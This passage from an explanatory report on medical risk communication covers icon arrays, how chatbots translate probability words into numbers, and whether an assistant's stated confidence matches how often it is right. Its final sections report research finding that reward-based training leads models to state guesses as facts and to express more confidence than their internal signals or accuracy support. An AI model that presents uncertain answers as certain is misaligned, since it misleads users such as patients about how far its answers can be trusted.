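| Groups of different sizes, numbers and arrays | 42% | 15% |
| Groups of the same size, numbers only | 56% | 6% |

Icon arrays prevented many of the errors that came from comparing groups of different sizes. For more numerate people, though, a common denominator worked better than a picture. An assistant that already uses a common denominator avoids much of this problem even without a picture.

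In a study of 96 Polish immigrants to Britain, arrays also helped, and they helped more when the text was in English than when it was in Polish. So they may be useful to people who consult an assistant in a second language. But some people also find graphs hard to read, and they gain less from arrays. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, cite evidence that labels explaining the array especially help these people.

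### How the design changes the reading

An array should show everyone in the group, not just the people who come to harm. Galesic and colleagues describe experiments in which some people saw numbers and others saw symbols for only the drivers who had accidents because of bad tyres. Those who saw the symbols were willing to pay more for better tyres. In a later experiment, pie charts and bar charts that included the drivers without accidents made the risk seem less serious than numbers did.

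Icon arrays that show the whole group have the same calming effect. When Galesic and colleagues presented invented cancers that killed 10% or 30% of people, participants rated the danger at 9.1 out of 15 with arrays and 10.3 with numbers. They also rated screening as less helpful with arrays (9.2) than with numbers (10.1). The calming effect may correct an exaggerated fear of a side effect, but it could also put someone off a useful test.

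The marked symbols in an icon array should be grouped together. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 American adults to imagine they had thyroid cancer and choose between two equally effective treatments. Both treatments caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%. Each participant saw these risks in one of ten versions of a 100-block array.

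When the marked blocks were grouped at the bottom, 78.8% of the less numerate participants and 86.3% of the more numerate ones recognised that the risk of fatigue was equal. When the blocks were scattered, only 68.8% and 73.3% did. Scattering the blocks suggests that harm occurs at random, but makes them hard to count. The other eight versions were animated, and none produced significantly better results than the still, grouped array. Some produced much worse results, especially one in which participants had to press a button to shuffle the blocks.

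Many people had trouble seeing small differences even with the grouped array. Only 46.9% of the less numerate participants who saw it could say which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems, when the arrays showed 16 blocks for one and 14 for the other. An assistant that draws two arrays should therefore also write out the difference, as in "2 more people in every 100".

Whether the symbols look like people seems to matter less, so plain circles are probably good enough. In *Blocks, Ovals, or People*, by Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012), about 1,500 Americans saw their own estimated risk of heart disease or stroke in one of six kinds of symbol. They remembered the approximate size of the risk better with the human figures used on restroom signs than with plain blocks. But how likely they felt they were to fall ill matched the risk shown most closely when the symbols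 were ovals, and even that correlation was weak (0.30). *Icon Arrays for Medical Risk Communication* (2024), an experiment with 866 Germans, compared smiley faces with human figures, and also compared black and white with red and yellow. Neither choice affected perceived risk or recall, though people liked the human figures better.

The number of symbols can matter more. Participants in the Berlin study rated screening as more helpful when the arrays had 1,000 circles instead of 100 (9.7 compared with 8.9 out of 15), although the proportions were identical. The cancers also seemed slightly more serious with 1,000 circles, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. An assistant that compares two options should use the same number of symbols for both.

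### Three recent tests

Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, randomly assigned 858 people in the UK, mostly mothers and pregnant women, to one of seven formats: arrays of 10 or 100 figures, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts and words. Participants had to pick the larger of two risks in four comparisons. Those who saw 100 figures did best, averaging 97.5% correct, but those who saw the next-best format averaged 95.8%.

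The clearest difference was between large and small arrays. When the risks were 2 and 4 in 100, 15% of people who saw ten figures chose wrongly, compared with 2% of those who saw 100. This makes sense, because 2 in 100 is only a fifth of one figure in a ten-figure array. Some of the least numerate participants preferred the smaller array, although they compared risks less well with it. If an assistant lets users choose their favourite picture, they may therefore pick one that makes risks harder to compare.

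The survey is weak evidence about people who struggle with numbers. About 86% of participants had been to university, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, and Bradley and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain the differences.

A vaccine experiment used a much larger array. In April 2021, American health authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a serious blood-clotting condition among about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, began testing whether a picture would make the news less alarming. Some participants had to scroll through a million dots, only one of which was red. Everyone then rated how much the news had put them off the vaccine, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a great deal).

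In the first experiment, with 1,052 people, the average was 0.53 with the array and 0.66 without it. In the second, with 851 people, the averages were 0.52 and 0.63. The array made a similar difference whether people had read the risk as "0.0001%", "6 in 6.8 million" or "6 people".

These results show that the array made people less averse to the vaccine, but they don't show that people understood the risk better. Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that the red dot may not have mattered, because scrolling through a million dots could by itself have taught people how large a million is. In the second experiment, another group saw 10,000 extra green dots for the lives the vaccine would save, and its average was almost the same, at 0.50. Still, people clearly need some help with tiny percentages. A 2025 paper by some of the same researchers gave this risk as about 0.000001%, a hundred times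 too low.

The third test found no benefit. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2024) asked 219 women to imagine they had had surgery for breast cancer. The women saw survival rates for no further treatment, hormone therapy, and hormone therapy with chemotherapy, and could look at these rates while they answered.

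| Format | Answered all three questions about the main message correctly | Answered all four questions about exact figures correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text in blocks | 84.4% | 41.6% |
| Bar chart | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| Icon array | 81.6% | 29.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Women with low health literacy, who had trouble with medical forms and written health information, understood the main message less well, and no format closed that gap.

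In a second experiment, with 282 women, bars showing how common each side effect was did not improve understanding either. But when the bars came without a description of the side effects, women with low health literacy felt better informed than women with high health literacy. A user's report that a picture helped is therefore poor evidence that they understood it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the text that researchers compare with the pictures. In the study of the invented heart drug, the text gave deaths in groups of different sizes, which invited a mistake that the arrays could prevent. The Dutch text already followed good practice, with a separate block for each treatment and figures out of 100, so a picture had less to add. Readers of that text also had no legend to decipher. *Effect of different visual presentations on the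 comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, is consistent with this explanation. It describes two experiments in which people understood a table of figures about equally well with and without icon arrays.

This doesn't explain everything, because arrays also helped people in Berlin who had read clear absolute risks. But those people read percentages and had to answer in people per 1,000. The arrays contained 1,000 circles, which may have made the conversion easier.

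The Dutch trial is good evidence against pictures having a large benefit over well-organised text, but it could have missed a small one. Van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues planned it to detect medium-sized effects, whereas the benefits in earlier research were mostly small to moderate. They add that some of their questions may have been too easy to reveal differences. Only 55 women saw the bar chart, and the treatments improved survival by only 4 or 5 percentage points, which is hard to see when 72 of 100 women survive without them.

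Pictures may also fail to offset stories that users have heard from other people. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, told 1,539 people that a headache treatment had worked for 87.3% of patients in a trial. An icon array made people more favourable to the treatment. A story about one patient it hadn't helped made them less favourable, by about as much with the array as without it, although the array had a circle around that patient to show that the figures already included her. If the woman with arthritis has a neighbour who bled on the tablet, an icon array is unlikely to cancel out that story.

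### Arrays, bar charts and lines

Icon arrays and bar charts often work about equally well. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* (Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman, 2022) cites a systematic review which found that both improve accuracy and comprehension, with neither clearly better. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* (Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in understanding between the two formats when they were used to present side effects.

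People's preferences also vary. Most patients who helped design the Dutch materials preferred bar charts, and some found the number of icons intense. In *Differences in Data Trustworthiness and Risk Perception between Bar Graphs and Pictograms*, people preferred the icons. The best choice depends more on what the reader needs to do than on which format people prefer.

| Task | Reasonable choice | Why |
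|---|---|---|
| See what share of a group comes to harm | Icon array | It shows the whole group |
| Compare several outcomes or treatments | Bar chart | It takes less space than several arrays |
| Follow a risk over many years | Line graph | It shows when the risk rises |
| Recall an exact figure | A number in the text | There is nothing to count |
| Place a tiny risk among larger ones | Number line with steps of ten | An ordinary scale would squeeze it against zero |

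Support for bar charts and line graphs comes mainly from expert recommendations. In one study of line graphs with 451 people, those who saw curves of how many patients were still alive scored 13 percentage points higher than those who saw curves of how many had died, but a larger study found no difference. Recchia and colleagues mention a clinical study in which patients who saw an icon array in addition to the numbers remembered the exact figures less well soon afterwards, but understood the general message equally well.

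None of these experiments tested number lines, so the last row of the table is only a suggestion. On an ordinary 10-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, the arthritis tablet's 0.05% risk of bleeding would be a twentieth of a millimetre from zero, too close to see. The risk would be visible if each step on the line stood for a tenfold change, but many readers might not realise how much smaller the risk gets with each step, as happened with the rarer European side-effect labels.

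The review Making Numbers Meaningful concludes that no format is best for every purpose. This holds for pictures too, partly because an icon array can make a danger feel smaller without making anyone's estimate of it more accurate.

### What a chat assistant can draw

None of these experiments tested pictures made by an AI assistant; researchers and designers made them all. The results therefore show what a correct, carefully designed picture can do, not how often an assistant would produce one. A useful test would give people the same answer from an assistant with and without a picture the assistant made, check the picture for errors, and measure what people understood.

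An assistant that can only produce text can still make a grid like the one at the start of this section. Colour-blind users can tell filled circles from hollow ones. Ten symbols per row will fit on most phones, but longer rows may wrap and break up the grid. To compare two treatments on a phone, the assistant should put one grid above the other, each with a caption such as "With the tablet: 3 of 100 people".

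An assistant that can run code can draw a neater picture and make sure that the number of marked symbols is right. An image generator is riskier because it may draw 4 marked people instead of 3, or 96 people in total instead of 100, and few users would count them. People in the comparison of bar graphs and pictograms tended to find pictograms more reliable, particularly if they had low health literacy. Users with low health literacy may therefore be the least likely to doubt a wrong picture, even though they most need a correct one.

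Very small risks are the hardest to draw. In a grid of 100 circles, the 5 in 10,000 risk with the tablet would fill a twentieth of one circle. A grid of 10,000 circles would be accurate, but it would need 250 rows of 40. The vaccine experiment suggests that scrolling through such a grid could reassure people, but it doesn't show that they would distinguish 5 marked circles with the tablet from 2 without it. The assistant could instead ask the woman to picture a town of 10,000 people like her, in which 5 would bleed in a year if they all took the tablet and 2 would bleed if none did.

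Users who listen to their answers need the same information in words. A screen reader may read out a text grid symbol by symbol, so the user could hear "white circle" 97 times. The assistant should first give the risk in a sentence and, where the software allows it, attach a short description to the picture and hide the individual symbols from the screen reader. A voice assistant can't show an array, but it can mention the people who aren't harmed: "Out of 100 people, 3 get this side effect and 97 don't."

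## Do AI systems use probability words as people do?

A language model learns its vocabulary from text that people wrote, and people attach very different numbers to words such as "rare" and "likely". The model's own usage matters when the woman with arthritis asks an assistant what number "rare" stands for in her leaflet, or when the assistant has found a rate of 5 in 10,000 and has to choose a word for it.

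Researchers test word-to-number and number-to-word translation separately, with tests like the ones psychologists give people. A round-trip test combines the two. For example, a model might call 30% "unlikely" and then be asked, in a new conversation that doesn't mention the 30%, what percentage "unlikely" means. An answer close to 30% shows that the model uses the word consistently. It doesn't show that people would agree, because a model that called 80% "unlikely" and then translated "unlikely" as 80% would also pass.

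### What chatbots make of "rare" and "common"

For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots in March 2025 what ten medical probability words meant, phrasing the questions as a patient might. When the chatbots could answer freely, most replies contained no number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number about 93% of the time, Grok 2.0 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. In a second experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to give a single probability. The table shows the average answers to calm questions about mild conditions, next to the European ranges and the lay averages from the 2021 review by Andreadis and colleagues.

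| Word | European range | Lay average | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
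| Likely | none | 72% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to lay usage than to the European definitions. This is clearly true for "rare" when the estimates are compared as ratios, since even Grok's 1.6% is 16 times the official maximum. For "common", it depends on the chatbot. Gemini's average was higher than the lay average of 59%, while Claude's was much nearer to the official limit of 10%. For the three labels that have an upper limit, 11 of the 12 chatbot averages lie between the official range and the lay average.

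If the woman asked ChatGPT-4o what "rare" meant in her leaflet and got its average answer, she would think her chance of bleeding was 4.9%. That is about 100 times too high, though the error is about half the average lay reader's.

The questions also varied in tone and in the seriousness of the condition. When the chatbots could answer freely, a serious condition multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number for 43% of the anxious questions, which implies about 19% of the calm ones if half the questions were anxious. Anxious wording also made replies 69% longer, and serious conditions 15% longer. Both made replies slightly easier to read, which Jackson and colleagues think could suit worried patients. But a worried patient who overestimates a risk may need the number more than a longer reply.

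When the chatbots had to give a number for a probability word, tone or severity significantly changed the number for 33 of the 40 chatbot-word pairs. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the numbers rose or fell, so it is unclear whether the chatbots take a word to mean a higher chance when the event is worse, as people tend to.

### Words without a context

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability expressions. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3 8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers presented each expression without a surrounding sentence because a model's answer to a question about an illness, for example, also reflects what it has learnt about how common that illness is. Each model gave ten answers per expression, each a whole number from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the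 results with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from people.

The models' average estimates for the expressions were in the same order as people's, and almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Estimates for that word also varied the most between models, as they do between people.

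For most other expressions, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. Adding the averages for opposite expressions gives an idea of how much higher. If "unlikely" and "likely" were equally far from 50%, such as 20% and 80%, they would total 100%.

| Pair | People's total | Models' total |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 98% | 100% |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93% | 96% |
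| Improbable and probable | 84% | 91% |
| Unlikely and likely | 85% | 96% |

The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" are, on average, about 5.5 points higher than people's. This difference is small compared with how much human readers disagree with one another about the same two words.

Petridis and colleagues warn that the shift could still give false reassurance. If a model used "unlikely" for a 25% chance of a side effect and patients took it to mean 18%, they would underestimate the risk. The shift seemed about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak. The warning assumes that a model uses a word for the same probability it assigns when interpreting that word. A test that only asks models to convert words into numbers can't establish this.

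Asking the models to explain their answers did not remove the shift. It made most models' answers steadier, but it increased the differences between models and produced some odd mistakes. In one trial, the small model gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the question.

### Everyday sentences, gender and Chinese

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) placed 17 expressions of probability in short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked several older models how probable the event was. It compared their answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17, and GPT-3.5 on 11. The medians for GPT-4 and people were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 apart for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical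 for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article about the version of this research published in *npj Complexity*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. Kejriwal adds that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made a model's estimates more rigid. The 2024 preprint gives little support for this claim, because the two pronouns produced almost the same results. The models' answers to gendered sentences did vary less than people's responses, but this was true for both pronouns. The gendered sentences were all about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones included forecasts and claims about facts, so any difference between gendered and neutral prompts could come from the topic rather than the pronoun.

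Switching to Chinese had a larger effect on some expressions. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation may explain the shift for "we doubt", because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean to suspect that something is true. Tang and colleagues had no data from Chinese readers for comparison, so a gap between the languages could reflect a real difference in how English and Chinese speakers use these expressions.

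All three studies found close agreement on some strong expressions and larger gaps on vaguer ones, but they disagree about the direction of the gaps. When the words had no context, models gave "possible" a much higher probability than people did on average. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also report that models attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, although their method does not separate the meaning of a word from how often the answers containing it are right. In the medical questions, three of the four chatbots gave "possible" a much lower probability than the lay average, but the chatbots' averages for "likely" and "probable" were about the same as people's.

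The setting probably accounts for much of this. Most medical complications are uncommon, and a model that takes this into account will give a lower number for "possible", as people do when an event has a low base rate. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Jackson's and Petridis's groups both tested GPT-4o. The human benchmarks also differ, since people's average for "possible" was 43% in one and 37% in the other.

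The gaps between AI systems and people should also be compared with the gaps among people. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases in the context of investment and medical advice. GPT-4 differed from people by about as much as people differ from one another, or by less, according to a summary in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024).

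### Reporting what someone else thinks

An assistant often has to pass on another person's uncertainty, for example when it summarises a doctor's letter. Belem and colleagues tested this with 94 people and ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Participants read sentences about claims nobody could verify, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and estimated how probable Maria thought this was. Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than individual people did, although the models' answers varied less than people's.

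The researchers then used trivia that a model could recognise as true or false. Only the probability word indicates the speaker's certainty, so the truth of the claim shouldn't affect the estimate. But across the six best models, the average estimate was 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People's answers changed much less. In a repeat with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower estimates for false claims, by 6 to 17 points.

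Belem and colleagues illustrate the effect with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote for passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Many editors would also tone down the vaccine headline, because readers will take it as news about vaccines, not about one team's opinion. But suppose a consultant's letter calls a rare diagnosis "probable", and the patient asks how sure the consultant is. A model that finds the diagnosis implausible might understate the consultant's certainty, although the consultant has examined the patient and the model hasn't. The model would do better to report the consultant's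 view first and then raise any doubt separately.

### From numbers to words

Other tests ask a model to choose a probability phrase based on data, which is closer to what an assistant does when it writes an answer. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one list, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, and GPT-4 had to describe the chance that the next height would also be below 99, using one of five phrases from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than random guessing, but often chose the same phrase when the conditions changed.

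For their round trip, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 whole numbers between 0 and 100 and ran each one five times. If a model starts with a number *x* and ends with *x̂*, the error is the distance between them, and the score is the average over all *N* trials:

$$\text{round-trip error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-\hat x_i|$$

A model that always answered 50% would have an average error of about 25 points. Some error is unavoidable, because a model has a limited number of words. If it uses only *n* different numbers, each has to cover a range 100/*n* points wide. Even if each number is in the middle of its range, the average error is a quarter of that width, or 25/*n* points. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its minimum average error was about 1.7 points.

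| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 points |

The large models were fairly consistent, but four small ones did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. This matters because companies often use small models when speed or cost is important. The test is also too coarse for most side effects. An error of 4.5 percentage points does little harm at 60%, but the smallest nonzero chance the test could include was 1%, 20 times the woman's risk of bleeding.

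### Choosing a phrase for a forecast

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models a harder task. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood, cancer or a severe allergic reaction. The researchers drew the estimates from a Beta distribution, a standard curve for values between 0 and 1. They varied its peak to represent the likelihood of the event, and how tightly the values clustered to represent the certainty of the forecast. The model then picked one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty.

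Their calibration score differs from the usual kind, which compares confidence with accuracy. It measures whether a model keeps its phrases in order. The calculation takes every pair of forecasts to which the model gave different phrases. A pair counts 1 if the forecast with the stronger phrase has the higher value, ½ if the values are equal, and 0 if they are the wrong way round. If *J* is the total, *J*<sub>max</sub> the number of pairs and *w* the number of phrases the model used, then

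$$\text{score}=\frac{J}{J_{\max}}\times\frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

Suppose a model calls forecasts of 15% and 65% "unlikely" and forecasts of 55% and 85% "likely". Three of the four pairs of an "unlikely" and a "likely" forecast are in the right order, which gives 0.75. Because the model used only two of the seven phrases, the second factor is 0.36, which lowers the score to 0.27. Choosing between two phrases at random would score about 0.18. A perfect score requires all seven phrases in the right order, but the model needn't use them for the same probabilities as anyone else. It could switch from "unlikely" to "likely" at 30% without lowering its score.

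The table gives the scores for four of the models. Consistency is the share of pairs of repeated answers in which the model chose the same likelihood phrase.

| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Gemma3 4B nearly always gave the same phrase when asked the same question again, although its phrases had little relation to the numbers. Getting the same word twice therefore doesn't show a user that the word fits. Telling the models the exact peak and clustering of each distribution didn't raise their scores, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

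In a separate check against published ranges for the likelihood phrases, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and the other models by 24 to 41. All nine tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood. This is the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues feared, since a model that attaches high numbers to words should choose words that sound too weak. The two studies used mostly different models and tasks, but together they suggest that how a model interprets a list of words doesn't reliably predict how it will write.

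The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. Every model relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", and the formula penalises that heavily. But even the least certain forecasts were fairly precise. For a forecast near 50%, about 95% of the estimates would lie within 14 points of the centre, so it was reasonable for a model never to call it "completely uncertain". The researchers also scored uncertainty by how tightly the distribution clustered, but the spread of the estimates also depends on where the distribution peaks. When they used the spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54. Both models still scored lower on uncertainty than on likelihood, but the gap was smaller than in the main results.

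### Readers in seven languages

A model whose probability words suit English readers could still mislead readers of other languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Between 7 and 10 native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest chance that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. This measures how people interpret a model's hedges, not which probabilities the model itself assigns to those words.

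Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence in the weakest hedges than most other readers did, and Japanese readers saw less in the strongest ones. Across all hedges, the average range was 47% to 69% for Italian readers, 39% to 61% for English readers and 34% to 60% for Japanese readers.

The evidence is too weak to attribute these differences to culture. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately in each language, so the Italian ones may have been stronger than the English ones, and ten people are too few to represent a country. Whatever the cause, an assistant that produces hedges this way will sound more confident in some languages than in others.

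Terranova and colleagues argue that a hedge should have a whole distribution of values instead of a single number. For each hedge, they look for the Beta distribution that best covers the readers' ranges. If reader *i* gave a range from *l<sub>i</sub>* to *u<sub>i</sub>*, and *F* is the share of the distribution below a given value, they choose the curve that maximises

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(F(u_i)-F(l_i)\bigr)$$

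The narrower the curve, the more readers agree on what a hedge means. Two hedges could both average 50% but differ greatly in how much readers agree on them, and a developer who knew only the averages couldn't tell which was safer to use. Even a curve can hide a split between two groups of readers. Readers' ranges fell into two separate groups for about 11% of the hedges, usually because of one unusual reader. Real disagreements were more common in Japanese. For example, some readers took a sentence meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now" as expressing almost no confidence, and others took it as expressing a moderate amount.

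### The leaflet's meaning or the public's

Developers could train an assistant to follow the European definitions or ordinary usage, but either choice would mislead some users. Suppose 1 in 10 people get a headache from the arthritis tablet. The leaflet lists this as "very common", which laypeople take, on average, to mean 60%. An assistant that followed the European definitions would match the leaflet but make the risk sound six times as high as it is. An assistant that followed ordinary usage would call a 10% chance "rare". The woman might then understand the risk correctly, but see headaches listed as "very common" in the leaflet and conclude that either the assistant or the leaflet was wrong.

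No probability word would correctly convey the risk of bleeding to laypeople, because they read even the weakest terms as far too high a chance. A compromise between the leaflet's meaning and the public's doesn't help either, because the chatbots that took "common" to mean 16.5% or 38.5% would be using the word differently from both the leaflet and most of the public.

The conflict mainly concerns the words an assistant writes. When a user asks what "rare" means in a European leaflet, the assistant should give the official definition, even if most people understand the word differently. There are only five labels, so developers could store the definitions in the software instead of relying on what the model learned in training. If the user writes that she "commonly" gets headaches, she isn't using the European scale, so lay usage is the better guide to what she means. If she is repeating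 her doctor's word, the assistant can't know which meaning the doctor intended and should suggest that she ask for the figure.

Jackson and colleagues fear that chatbots which share the public's interpretations of probability words will amplify misunderstandings of medical risk. This objection is strong when a chatbot explains a leaflet, but weaker when it chooses its own words, because readers are more likely to understand a word used in the sense they give it. But readers disagree so much about these words that no single meaning would suit them all. An assistant that has the figure can avoid choosing a meaning by giving the number first and attributing the label to the leaflet: "About 5 in 10,000 people have this bleeding in their first year. Your leaflet calls that 'rare'."

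## Does an assistant's stated confidence match how often it is right?

An assistant that tells the woman with arthritis it is "fairly confident" can mislead her about its reliability in two ways. The wording may not match the model's internal confidence, and that confidence may not match how often the model is right.

### Measuring confidence

A language model writes its answer in short pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The measure of internal confidence that needs the least computation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. But companies often hide these probabilities, and the measure is sensitive to phrasing. If a model divides its probability evenly between "with food" and "at mealtimes", it looks unsure even though both phrases mean the same thing.

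Asking the same question many times avoids that problem. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 further answers to each question and had another model judge which of them contradicted the original. If *c* of *k* further answers contradict it, the internal confidence is

$$\mathrm{conf}=1-\frac{c}{k}$$

This takes 20 extra answers for every question, so it suits research better than everyday use.

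A third method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model stated. Both separated right from wrong forecasts equally well, but the probe was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, versus 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

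None of these measures guarantees accuracy. A model that has confused the woman's tablet with another may give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20.

An assistant can express confidence with a percentage, a hedge or a refusal to answer. A percentage is already a number, but to put a number on a hedge, researchers ask people or another model how likely the claim sounds from the wording alone. They call the result decisiveness. A statement with no hedge counts as close to 100%.

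### The same answer six times out of ten

Suppose the woman asks whether to take the tablet with food, and a researcher separately puts the same question to the model ten times. The model answers "with food" six times and "on an empty stomach" four times, so its internal confidence in "with food" is about 60%. The woman sees only one answer, "Take it with food", which sounds certain.

Yona and colleagues score this kind of mismatch by subtracting the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence from 1. For an answer that makes *n* claims, the score is

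$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}_i-\mathrm{conf}_i\bigr|$$

The flat answer scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the assistant had written "you should probably take it with food", and readers had taken that to mean 70%, it would have scored 0.9. These scores are rough, though, because six matching answers out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

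With a simple average of these scores, a model that has high internal confidence in nearly every answer could do well by stating them all as certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands by internal confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.95 in the top band and 0.05 in the bottom one, and averages 0.5 across all ten. A model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence also scores 0.5, and one whose wording matches it perfectly scores 1.

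### Why models state guesses as facts

The five models that Yona and colleagues tested, from the GPT and Gemini families, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when asked questions without being told to hedge. None of them hedged, although even the most confident model averaged only about 80% internal confidence on one of the two question sets. Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6 because the models often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones without hedging.

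In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found the same reluctance in nine models from 2023. Only 5% of answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for one, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. The hedges did carry some information, since 68% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 47% of confident ones.

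Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Versions of GPT-3 from before this stage hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the version from after it did the reverse. An openly available reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges.

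The human ratings behind that reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking certainty. They may have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were poor, in which case the hedging was warranted. Either way, a model trained on these choices would learn that hedging lowers its score.

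*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also points to reward-based training, citing an account by Xie and colleagues in which such training makes models overconfident, while learning to imitate example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence. The effect on wording is less clear. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared three successive training stages of one small model, Tülu 3. Across these stages, its score rose slightly from 0.52 to 0.55 with the best instruction to express uncertainty, but fell from 0.40 to 0.38 without any instruction. Further training may have made the model better at hedging when asked, but no more likely to hedge otherwise.

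### Hedges compared with percentages

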